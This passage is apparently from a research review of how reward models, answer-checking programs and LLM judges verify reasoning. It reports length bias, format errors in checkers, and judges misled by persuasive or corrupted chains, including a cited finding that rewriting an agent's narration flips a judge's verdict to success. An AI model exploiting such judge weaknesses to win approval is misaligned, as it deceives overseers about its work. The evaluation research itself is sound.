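Some reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference reward models on GSM8K problems. It measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, first with a correct answer of about 171 words and then with a wordy version of about 477. The wrong answers averaged 184 words. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones did so less often. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

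Fein and colleagues reduced both biases with a simpler method than CoLD's. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately for wordy and concise answers, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then removed this direction from each activation h by replacing h with h − (p · h)p. This greatly narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

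### Length that comes with errors

All of these experiments used solutions that had been lengthened on purpose. When length varies naturally, longer solutions are more often wrong, at least for models trained to reason at length. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, though their lengths overlapped a lot across the two groups.

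Longer chains are more often wrong partly because hard problems lead to both longer chains and more mistakes. Difficulty can't fully explain the pattern, which also holds within a single problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 problems from two small reasoning models and kept the problems with both correct and wrong responses. On the same problem, wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also found that longer chains were less accurate within the same question, across ten models. It suggests that length partly reflects abandoned lines of reasoning. The share of steps in these failed branches predicted correctness better than length did, and removing a failed branch from wrong chains made the model considerably more accurate.

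A verifier could therefore do quite well by looking only at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured this using AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Length alone scored between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500 for eight models. On unfamiliar kinds of question, its score fell by between 0.079 and 0.220, more than that of any other signal in the study, as one would expect of a shortcut.

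The pattern also depends on the solver. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 solutions into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3 percent in the middle-length groups and fell to 44.4 percent in the longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by only about 27 points, and its longest group wasn't the worst. A verifier trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions that had learned to reject long chains would reject too many of QwQ-32B's.

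These findings make a correlation between a verifier's scores and length hard to interpret. A verifier that checks every step will give long chains lower scores if they contain more errors, and so will one that only counts words. Lengthening a chain without changing its content distinguishes these verifiers, as does comparing chains of similar length, which a later section describes.

Part of the correlation may come from the grading, if some long answers count as errors only because of their format. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* notes that its grader marks a response wrong when it can't match the response to one of the options offered, and that such responses tend to be longer.

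### Programs that reject correct answers

Many reasoning systems rely on a program that compares the solver's final answer with a reference. These programs don't check the reasoning, but they often supply the correctness labels for training and testing verifiers. If a program mislabels answers because of their formatting, a verifier trained on those labels can learn the same mistakes.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four such programs. The audit rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a full stop after ½, and has the program compare the two versions. They are equivalent by construction, so every rejection is an error and nobody has to judge the cases. Other rewrites change the meaning, so every acceptance is an error. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

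Two of the programs use the same library, Math-Verify, with one set to read answers in LaTeX and the other to read plain expressions. The third tidies up both answers as text and compares them. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

Xin counts a rejection as a defect only if the program claims to handle that form of answer. The main comparison therefore tests the programs on different sets of answers, although the paper describes the inputs as identical. The last column of the table compares all four programs on the same 31,266 pairs, using Xin's counts for the forms that each program doesn't claim to handle.

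| Program | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all equivalent forms |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 95.2% | About 87% |
| Match, number, algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8% | About 42% |

The same solver could get quite different accuracy figures depending on the program and its settings. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9 percent of the pairs, though some of these pairs contained forms that the plain setting was not designed to read.

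The three-stage program never rejected an equivalent answer; it failed only by crashing or otherwise reaching no verdict. Xin contrasts this with the text comparison, which always reaches a verdict but sometimes rejects correct answers. Judging by the counts, though, the two seem to fail on nearly the same answers.

Spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93.0 percent of the LaTeX setting's failures. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematical notation. But the share partly reflects the audit's design, since about half of all the rewritten answers were of this kind. The rejection rates are a better guide, and the LaTeX setting rejected sets about as often (37.5 percent) as changes to spacing and punctuation (37.2 percent). Real solvers won't produce these forms in the same proportions, so none of these figures is an error rate for ordinary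 use. Still, solvers often write a stray full stop, and that should be easy to fix.

Errors in the other direction, where a program accepts a wrong answer, were rarer but very regular. The three-stage program accepts numbers that differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the correct number was smaller. The other three programs rejected all of these wrong answers.

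An error this regular can turn into a shortcut. Suppose a program accepts "6" as the pens answer but rejects "6." with a full stop. In Monte Carlo labelling, every continuation that ends in a full stop would then count as a failure. If one style of solution tends to end that way, a PRM trained on those labels could learn to score that style low even when the steps are sound. Xin ran no training experiments, so how much this happens in practice is unknown.

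Even a program that recognised every equivalent answer wouldn't check the steps. It would accept the pens chain that begins 12 × 3 = 46 and still ends in 6. Labels based on final answers were enough for *EST-PRM* because the inserted errors changed the final answer, and people decided the 2.4 percent of cases where the program couldn't extract one. When a wrong step leads to a right answer, these labels can't show whether a verifier checks steps.

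### The boxed answer or the complete response

A language model can compare answers more flexibly than a program, and it can also read the reasoning. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the reasoning helps. They collected about 4,000 advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with responses from QwQ-32B averaging 4,553 tokens. They gave each verifier the question, the reference answer, and either the complete response or only its boxed final answer.

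With its verdict limited to eight tokens, xVerify-9B-C, the best of the specialised verifiers, was 89.07 percent accurate when given the boxed answer and 90.96 percent accurate when given the complete response. Accuracy rose from 91.78 to 93.78 percent in physics but fell from 96.48 to 96.28 percent in chemistry. The other figures imply that mathematics gained most, rising from about 79 to 83 percent.

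There are simpler explanations for this than the verifier having checked the reasoning. A boxed answer may leave out a unit, one part of a longer answer, or the definition of a symbol, and the rest of the response can supply it. The human annotators also used the complete response as context when they labelled each case, so a verifier given the same text should agree with them more often.

The labels in *VerifyBench* record whether a response agrees with the reference answer. If a solver derived the right result but gave a wrong final answer, the annotators marked the response wrong. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a verifier would detect a faulty step on the way to a correct answer. A verifier with the reference in its prompt only has to find the response's final answer and compare the two, without following the steps or solving the problem.

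Raising the output limit from eight tokens to 4,000 gave the models room to write out their reasoning, but xVerify-9B-C scored practically the same on complete responses, at 90.86 percent with the higher limit. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model used as an LLM judge, dropped from 85.34 to 81.20 percent with the same change. Qwen3-14B, another general model, gave no valid verdict within eight tokens but scored 91.11 percent with the higher limit, the best result on complete responses. Comparisons of LLM judges can therefore depend on the output limit as well as the input.

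Flexible judges can also accept replies they should reject, a risk that strict programs mostly avoid. In 2025, researchers found that LLM judges sometimes accepted replies with no content.

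## Judges shown the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning

The best specialised verifier in *VerifyBench* gained little from seeing the complete response when it also had a reference answer. The reasoning chain can influence a judge much more when there is no reference answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested ten LLM judges on the same answers with and without the chain. Most accepted many more wrong answers when the chain was included.

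### Two prompts and four measures

In the main experiment, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from each of four data sets. Natural Questions has questions about single facts, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K and MATH500 contain math problems. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

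The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, with no reasoning before the verdict. Tu and colleagues count "uncertain" as a rejection, although it also covers honest doubt. They report four measures:

- **Agreement** is the share of verdicts that match the truth.
- **Pass rate** is the share of answers the judge accepts.
- **False acceptance** is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted.
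- **False rejection** is the share of answers that are right but rejected.

The last two are shares of all answers, which makes some failures look smaller than they are. On Natural Questions, where only 23.2 percent of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's false acceptance rose from 38.2 to 65.8 percent of all answers when it saw the chain. Since 76.8 percent of the answers were wrong, the model accepted about 50 percent of the wrong answers without the chain and 86 percent with it.

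### Lenient judges and strict judges

The table gives results, in percent, for five of the judges on Natural Questions, first with the answer alone and then with the chain. The last three columns come from Tu and colleagues' figures in the same way, and the discrimination gap uses unrounded values.

| Judge | Agreement | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
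| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 50 → 86 | 84 → 96 | 35 → 10 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4 → 52.8 | 19 → 57 | 75 → 85 | 56 → 28 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 74.0 | 30 → 29 | 89 → 83 | 58 → 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 45 → 23 | 91 → 75 | 46 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 29 → 8 | 91 → 56 | 62 → 48 |

Tu and colleagues call the last three judges strong because they are large and answer such questions well themselves. They call the other seven weak. Agreement fell for all seven weak judges when the chain was added. Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 57.8 to 88.0 percent, mostly because it accepted more wrong answers. On 34.0 percent of all questions, it rejected a wrong answer shown alone but accepted it with its chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on 0.6 percent of questions, and on 16.6 percent it accepted a wrong answer shown alone but correctly rejected it with its chain.

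Qwen3-8B was judging its own answers here, but a preference for its own writing can't be the main explanation, because the Llama and GLM judges also became more lenient.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the chain as evidence. The agreement figures are weak evidence for this, because a judge can easily gain agreement by becoming stricter. One that rejected every answer in this data set would have reached 76.8 percent. With the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement rose by about 8 points even though its discrimination gap shrank. Its acceptance rate fell by 21 points for wrong answers and by 34 points for right ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 provides better evidence that a judge can use the chain, since its gap grew by about 5 points. However, the sample had only 116 right answers, so a change of that size could be chance.

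### When nearly every answer is right

A high share of right answers has the opposite effect and rewards leniency. Suppose a share p of the answers is right, and showing the chain raises the acceptance rate by u for right answers and by v for wrong ones. Agreement then changes by

p · u − (1 − p) · v.

On Natural Questions, where p is 0.232, agreement rises only if acceptance of right answers rises more than 3.3 times as much as acceptance of wrong ones. On GSM8K, where p is 0.94, agreement rises unless acceptance of wrong answers rises more than about 16 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

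Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning chain raised its agreement on GSM8K from 75.2 percent to 94.6 percent, barely above the 94.0 percent that a judge would have scored by accepting every answer unread. Its rejections of right answers fell from 112 to one, which helps anyone who mainly wants to avoid losing good solutions. But it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers in the sample, up from 12 without the chain, which made it nearly useless for catching errors. Its discrimination gap fell from 36 to 13 points.

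Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, warn about the same problem and propose a measure that avoids it. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the judge assessed it correctly from the answer alone. They then calculate the judge's accuracy with the chain in each group and average the four figures. A judge that accepts every answer scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong answers, so it averages 0.5 however often the solver is right. The accuracy in each group also shows whether the chains correct the judge's mistakes or cause new ones.

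To deal with the problem, Tu and colleagues tested six judges on a balanced subset of MATH500, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers. The counts below are converted from their percentages.

| Judge | Agreement | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 → 57.9% | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 → 56.4% | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 63.6% | 52 → 49 | 14 → 2 |
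| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6 → 56.4% | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7 → 90.0% | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6 → 62.1% | 49 → 38 | 2 → 15 |

Both Qwen judges lose the apparent gains they showed on GSM8K, and none of the three strong judges did better with the reasoning chain. Only Llama improved, but its figures are doubtful. It accepted 25 wrong answers with the chain on the full MATH500 set, so it can hardly have accepted the 49 reported for a subset of the same problems.

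The division into weak and strong judges also does not hold here. DeepSeek-V3.1 became stricter on Natural Questions when it saw the reasoning chains, but in mathematics it accepted almost every answer with or without them. A judge's behaviour on one subject is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

### Chains from a stronger solver

The strong judges did much worse when the answers and chains came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which got 46.4 percent of the Natural Questions sample right. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 88.0 percent with the answer alone to 51.6 percent with the chain, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 90.0 to 55.8 percent. All six judges tested on these chains lost at least 25 percentage points. GPT-4o accepted 17 percent of wrong answers without the chain and 87 percent with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 12 percent without it and 63 percent with it.

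GPT-4o rejected most of the stronger solver's wrong answers when it saw them alone, so the chain must have changed its verdict. The judge's lack of knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation, even if a stronger solver makes mistakes only on hard questions. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's chains look plausible and well organised even when they lead to a wrong answer, though they didn't measure this.

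*Variation in Verification* (2025) also finds that verifiers reject a smaller share of wrong answers as the solver gets stronger, even when the verifiers reason before giving a verdict. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with wrong answers to general-knowledge questions that their judges had rejected from the answer alone. After reading the solver's explanation, the judges still rejected 66 percent of these for Llama 3.1 8B but only 28 percent for the stronger DeepSeek-V3. The judges could reason before the answer-only verdict but not before the second one, which may have made them more likely to accept wrong answers. But this was true for both solvers, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

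### Inserting irrelevant facts

Natural chains differ in many ways at once, so Tu and colleagues also edited them. They added four sentences of unrelated common knowledge, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, to the beginning or end of a chain. They then made some of these sentences false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. The answer stayed the same, so the edits should not have changed the verdict of a judge asked only whether the answer was correct.

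The true sentences nearly serve as the control that PRM-BiasBench lacked for its false assumptions. The table shows pass rates in percent for a new sample of Natural Questions. Qwen3-8B had answered 44.8 percent of these questions correctly.

| Judge | Unedited chain | True facts at the start | One fact made false, at the start | True facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 86.0 |
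| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Inserting true facts at the start lowered the pass rate by about 30 points for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. Making one of those facts false lowered it by only another 2 to 5 points, so most of the drop came from the interruption itself. A test that inserted only false facts would have shown a large drop, which might have been taken as evidence that the judges detected errors.

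More false facts had no consistent effect. With three false sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell further, to 47.6 percent, but GPT-4o's was 23.4 percent, higher than with four true sentences. Tu and colleagues call this last version entirely false, although its fourth sentence, about the Pacific Ocean and Mount Everest, is true as printed. It contains fewer false claims than the version before it, so the experiment doesn't properly test whether judges respond to the number of errors.

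The paper attributes the effect of the inserted true facts to disrupted fluency, but "coherence" would be a better word, since each inserted sentence is fluent by itself. A judge can be sensitive to this disruption without judging answers well. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0 percent of answers after the insertion, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones. For the other judges, the published pass rates don't show whether the extra rejections fell mainly on right or wrong answers. Knowing this would help distinguish a judge that becomes suspicious of a particular argument from one that marks down anything odd.

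### Room to think

Tu and colleagues didn't let the judges reason before giving a verdict, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This restriction makes the answer-only condition unusually hard in mathematics. A judge that has to say at once whether each person pays 6 dollars for the pens can't multiply, subtract and divide first. The chain may help by supplying the calculations that the judge couldn't do.

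Zhu and colleagues tested this on 40 solutions to MATH500 problems, with GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judges. In some conditions, the judges could write up to 256 tokens before giving a verdict.

| What the judge sees | Immediate verdict | Verdict after thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Answer and chain | 84.8% | 90.8% |

Letting judges think before ruling on the answer alone raised their accuracy about as much as showing them the chain did. The starting figure of 55.0 percent is low because the team chose solutions so that about half of the immediate answer-only verdicts would be wrong. This exaggerates both improvements but doesn't affect the comparison between 85.0 and 84.8 percent. On this small sample, the chain added about 6 points for judges that could think briefly, compared with 30 for judges that answered immediately.

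The 19 students who judged the same solutions were right 83.6 percent of the time with the answer alone and 80.9 percent with the chain. Chains may matter more to people who can't solve the problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave hard science problems to people with only a high-school education. Those who saw a full chain accepted 76 percent of right answers, compared with 61 percent for those who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

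### Newer judges

Tu and colleagues' ten judges all date from 2024 or 2025. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about images. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 wrong and 84 right. On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 28.6 percent when they also saw its reasoning chain. They also rejected fewer right answers when they saw the chain, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, which makes the problem hard to see from accuracy alone.

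The effect was strongest in open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Among the newer proprietary judges, GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4 percent of wrong answers when shown the answer alone and 27.1 percent when also shown the chain. The rejection rate rose with the chain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 61.5 to 63.5 percent, and for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 28.1 to 34.4 percent.

Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general readiness to accept. Let A be the share of right answers it accepts and B the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability d′ and the criterion c are then

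d′ = z(A) − z(B) and c = −½ · (z(A) + z(B)).

A higher d′ means a judge is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. With explanations, the average c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the kind of explanation, while d′ showed no clear change. The explanations mostly made the judges more lenient. Extra text alone doesn't account for this, since explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter.

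On Natural Questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.59 when it saw the chain, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 1.49 to 1.40. Both judges' agreement rose because they became stricter, and by this measure neither got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B became more lenient, and its d′ also fell, from 1.02 to 0.65. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose, but that estimate is unreliable because it depends on a single rejected right answer.

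A judge can accept a wrong answer even to a question it can answer correctly. Cai and colleagues paired easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93 percent of the time, with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84 percent of these answers when they were shown alone and 77 percent when they came with a persuasive argument. In the main set, judges told to answer the question themselves first rejected more wrong answers on average, but the benefit varied between models.

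Judges of agents have a similar weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's narration, while leaving its actions and observations unchanged, could change a judge's verdict from failure to success.

A written account of how an answer was checked can also make judges too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, which always included the evidence of any error. Each recommendation appeared either alone or with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it. The judges caught at least 99 percent of the errors on average in every condition, even when the account contained a false claim that the assistant had verified the requirement the restaurant failed. But they rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations shown alone and 60 percent of those with the most detailed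 account. The rejection rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed fairly little, while Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 58 to 96 percent.

These judges had reviews to check, and their instructions warned them that the assistant was sometimes wrong. On Natural Questions, a judge can check the chain only against its own memory, so a confident chain can more easily persuade it. In about 60 percent of the wrongful rejections based on reviews, the judge said it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant's name, that complaint disappeared and wrongful rejections became much less common. For the three open models, wrongful rejections still increased as the account became more detailed, from 25 to 65 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B, often because the judge treated a requirement as unmet if no review confirmed it.

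## Changing only the reasoning while the evidence and answer stay fixed

Showing a judge the reasoning chain gives it more text, more facts and a more confident tone at once, so if its verdict changes, we can't tell which of these mattered. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, kept the chain in place, changed only its claims, and gave the judge the passages it needed to check them. When the changes made the reasoning false, the judge usually kept its answer but often no longer judged that the evidence supported that answer.

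### Five versions of each case

The study uses 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages. MuSiQue supplied 200 of them, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA supplied 100 each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote a candidate answer and a chain for each question, and later acted as the judge. The judge always saw the same question, passages and candidate answer, with one of five versions of the reasoning:

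- **None.** The judge sees no chain.
- **Original.** The chain is as the model wrote it.
- **Paraphrase.** The wording changes, but names, dates and relations stay the same.
- **Swapped entity.** A key name, date, place or relation becomes a wrong one. One edited chain made Fiorello La Guardia mayor of Chicago instead of New York.
- **Conflicting answer.** The chain now points to a plausible answer other than the candidate.

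The judge returned a final answer, which could differ from the candidate answer, and a support verdict (yes or no) on whether the evidence supported the answer. The main prompt also included an instruction to check the reasoning against the evidence.

Let Aᵢ(c) and Sᵢ(c) be the answer and the support verdict for question i under version c, and let r be the original chain. The two main measures are

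answers changed = (1/n) · Σ 1[Aᵢ(c) ≠ Aᵢ(r)]

verdicts changed = (1/n) · Σ 1[Sᵢ(c) ≠ Sᵢ(r)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A third measure is the share of changed verdicts that came with a changed answer. The table gives the first two in percent, with verdicts before answers.

| Reasoning shown | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 / 2.0 | 3.0 / 1.0 | 4.0 / 3.0 |
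| Paraphrase | 4.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Swapped entity | 41.0 / 6.5 | 34.0 / 2.0 | 55.0 / 15.0 |
| Conflicting answer | 42.5 / 12.0 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 51.0 / 30.0 |

Corrupting the chain changed 34 to 55 percent of support verdicts, while paraphrasing it changed 1 to 4 percent. The answer usually stayed the same when the verdict changed. With swapped entities on HotpotQA, for example, the answer changed in only one of the 34 cases where the verdict did.

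The original reasoning added almost nothing to the judge's accuracy. On MuSiQue, 52.0 percent of answers matched the reference with the reasoning and 51.5 percent without it. On each of the other two data sets, accuracy was one point lower with the reasoning. But the design left little room for a gain. The judge already had a candidate answer from the same model that wrote the reasoning, and showing the reasoning changed at most 3 percent of the judge's answers.

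### Changes that cancel out

Removing the reasoning changed 28 of the 200 MuSiQue verdicts, yet the share of answers accepted as supported rose only from 85.5 to 86.5 percent. So 15 verdicts must have changed from unsupported to supported and 13 the other way. Zhang and Wu describe the results with and without the original chain as close, but this is true only of the averages.

Their significance test can't detect this either. McNemar's test compares the number of verdicts that changed in one direction, b, with the number that changed in the other, c. The exact p-value is twice the probability of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. For paraphrases on MuSiQue, the published rates imply a split of 5 to 3, which gives p = 0.727. A split of 15 to 13 would give an even higher p-value, although 28 verdicts would have changed instead of 8.

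By contrast, when corrupting the reasoning changed a verdict, the change was nearly always from supported to unsupported. With swapped entities, this was true of 80 of the 82 changed verdicts on MuSiQue and all 34 on HotpotQA.

### What the controls rule out

The judge changed few verdicts after a paraphrase, so it wasn't reacting to just any new wording. But a swapped entity also puts an unexpected name into the text, which the paraphrase control doesn't test. A closer control would replace one correct name with another for the same thing, such as "New York" with "New York City". The judge's notes partly fill this gap. When a corruption changed a verdict, the note mentioned the altered name, date or answer in 65 to 79 percent of cases, so the judge had often found the specific fault. This is better evidence than Tu and colleagues' inserted facts, which lowered acceptance even when true.

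Hosted models can also give different outputs for the same input. To measure this noise, Zhang and Wu ran the judge a second time on all 400 original chains. Six support verdicts changed, all on MuSiQue, which is 3 percent of the verdicts there. Paraphrases changed 4 percent on MuSiQue, about the same as the noise. The 14 percent that changed when the reasoning was missing is well above the noise.

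The main prompt included an instruction to check the reasoning, which might have been the only reason the judge rejected corrupted chains. Zhang and Wu therefore tried a neutral prompt, asking the judge only whether the answer was supported. With this prompt, paraphrases changed 0 to 2.5 percent of verdicts and corruptions changed 10 to 22 percent. The instruction evidently makes the effect much larger but does not account for all of it. The weakest result is for conflicting answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 14 of 100 verdicts changed and the p-value was just under 0.06. That p-value is consistent with 11 verdicts changing in one direction and 3 in the other, which is weak evidence of a shift in one direction.

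Answers may also have stayed stable because the judge copied the candidate answer. In a further test on HotpotQA, the judge had to produce its own answer from the passages and the chain. Swapped entities then changed 13 percent of answers and 60 percent of support verdicts, and conflicting answers changed 22 and 50 percent, respectively. Copying therefore can't explain the whole difference between answers and verdicts, though the chain itself may still have named the candidate answer. Accuracy was 68 percent with the original reasoning and 64 percent without it. A chain may help a judge that has to find the answer itself, but a four-point difference on 100 questions could easily be chance.

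Bad reasoning can still change the final answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where many questions are comparisons with few possible answers, the conflicting chains lowered accuracy from 77 to 60 percent. They changed 30 answers, 12 of them without changing the support verdict. Based on the published rates, at most four of the 100 questions were judged unsupported both times, so in at least eight of those 12 cases the judge changed its answer and still reported support. Some of these changes may be rewording. In the rest, the judge would have adopted the false chain's answer and approved it, which would be the most serious failure in the study.

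### What people found in the edits

A language model wrote the paraphrases and corruptions, and some were faulty. People judged 42 of 48 sampled corruptions valid. Of 50 paraphrases, they judged 36 strictly valid and another seven acceptable despite minor changes. These faults would tend to make the contrast look smaller than it is, because a bad paraphrase may change the meaning and a bad corruption may leave the chain sound. No support verdict changed among the 43 acceptable paraphrases, but with a sample that small, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 7 percent.

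Across the 42 valid corruptions, the judge rejected a right answer because of the corrupted chain in 13 cases and kept accepting the output in 16. In the other 13, either the corruption had also made the answer wrong or the rejection was appropriate.

To check the support verdicts, an annotator labelled 50 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The cases were chosen to include the most informative ones. The annotator agreed with 19 of 20 rejections of corrupted chains. The annotator also reviewed ten corrupted chains that the judge had accepted, and rejected nine or marked them as unclear. Ten hand-picked cases can't give an error rate. Because the annotator labelled each answer together with the reasoning shown, these nine cases show that the judge accepted bad reasoning, not that the answers were wrong.

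### One verdict for two questions

A single support verdict can mix a judgment about the answer with one about the reasoning. Zhang and Wu separated them on HotpotQA by asking the judge for each, plus an overall verdict. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the judge said yes.

| Reasoning shown | Answer supported | Reasoning faithful | Whole output supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 |
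| Paraphrase | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapped entity | 90 | 12 | 12 |
| Conflicting answer | 84 | 11 | 9 |

The judge still found most answers supported but called most of the corrupted reasoning unfaithful, and its overall verdict followed its assessment of the reasoning. The new prompt might have caused this split, so Zhang and Wu rechecked correct answers that the judge had rejected when giving a single verdict. When asked about the answer separately, the judge called it supported in 16 of the 24 cases with swapped entities and 10 of the 19 with conflicting answers.

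Asking about the reasoning separately also exposed errors that the single verdict missed. With swapped entities, the judge accepted 66 of the 100 corrupted outputs under the single verdict, but when asked directly, it called the reasoning unfaithful in 54 of those 66. Its discrimination gap between original and corrupted chains was 34 points with the single verdict and 88 points with the verdict on the reasoning. The judge called every original and paraphrased chain faithful, so general suspicion doesn't explain the larger gap. When the judge seems to trust a bad chain too much, it may often be judging the answer instead of the reasoning.

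That perfect record on the originals is a little doubtful. In an audit of 100 unedited chains from the three data sets, people found 11 whose reasoning was unfaithful to the evidence, including two from HotpotQA. If those two were among the 100 chains in the test, the judge missed both. Two cases are weak evidence, but errors a model plants on purpose may be easier to find than errors it makes by accident.

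Other judges may not separate the two questions as clearly. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write right answers with deliberately flawed explanations and then judge their own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between a model's writing and its judging, GPT-4o scored 1.00, a DeepSeek model 0.65 and GPT-5 −0.05. A low score may mean that the model overlooked the flaw or that it never wrote a flawed explanation.

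### A judge that hardly reacted

The size of the effect depended heavily on the judge. On the HotpotQA questions, corruptions changed 75 to 77 percent of verdicts for Qwen3.7-Plus and 28 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 2 to 8 percent for a judge that Zhang and Wu call DeepSeek-R1. R1 reasons at length before replying. Paraphrases changed none of this judge's verdicts, and 96 percent of its answers stayed the same.

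The judge that hardly reacted was probably not R1, however. Zhang and Wu ran this check in July 2026 under the model name "deepseek-reasoner". According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), that name had pointed since 24 April to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. The company planned to retire the name on 24 July. The judge was therefore probably the same model as the main judge.

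If the main judge ran without thinking, the comparison suggests that thinking made the same model far less sensitive to the chain. But thinking is on by default, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide, and Zhang and Wu don't say whether they turned it off. If they left it on, the clearest remaining difference is the output limit, which was 512 tokens for the main judge and 4,096 for this one.

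The judge may have reacted weakly because it ignored the chain, or because it settled the question from the passages, which is a form of re-solving, and gave the chain little weight. Both explanations predict a stable verdict, since the passages never changed. Results on MuSiQue offer some indirect support for the second, though they come from the main judge. Conflicting chains changed 32 percent of its verdicts on questions that combine two facts and about 54 percent on those that combine three or four. This pattern would be expected if the judge relied less on the chain when it could easily find the answer itself.

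Asking this judge for a separate verdict on the reasoning would help show whether it ignored the chain or read it but relied on the evidence, since only a judge that had read the chain could tell a corrupted one from the original. Its written thinking might also mention the swapped names, which would suggest that it had read the chain.

Ignoring a false chain is useful if the judge only has to assess the answer. But a judge that does this separates sound from corrupted reasoning by at most 8 points, so its approval is almost no evidence that the reasoning is sound.

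### Whether rejecting a right answer is a mistake

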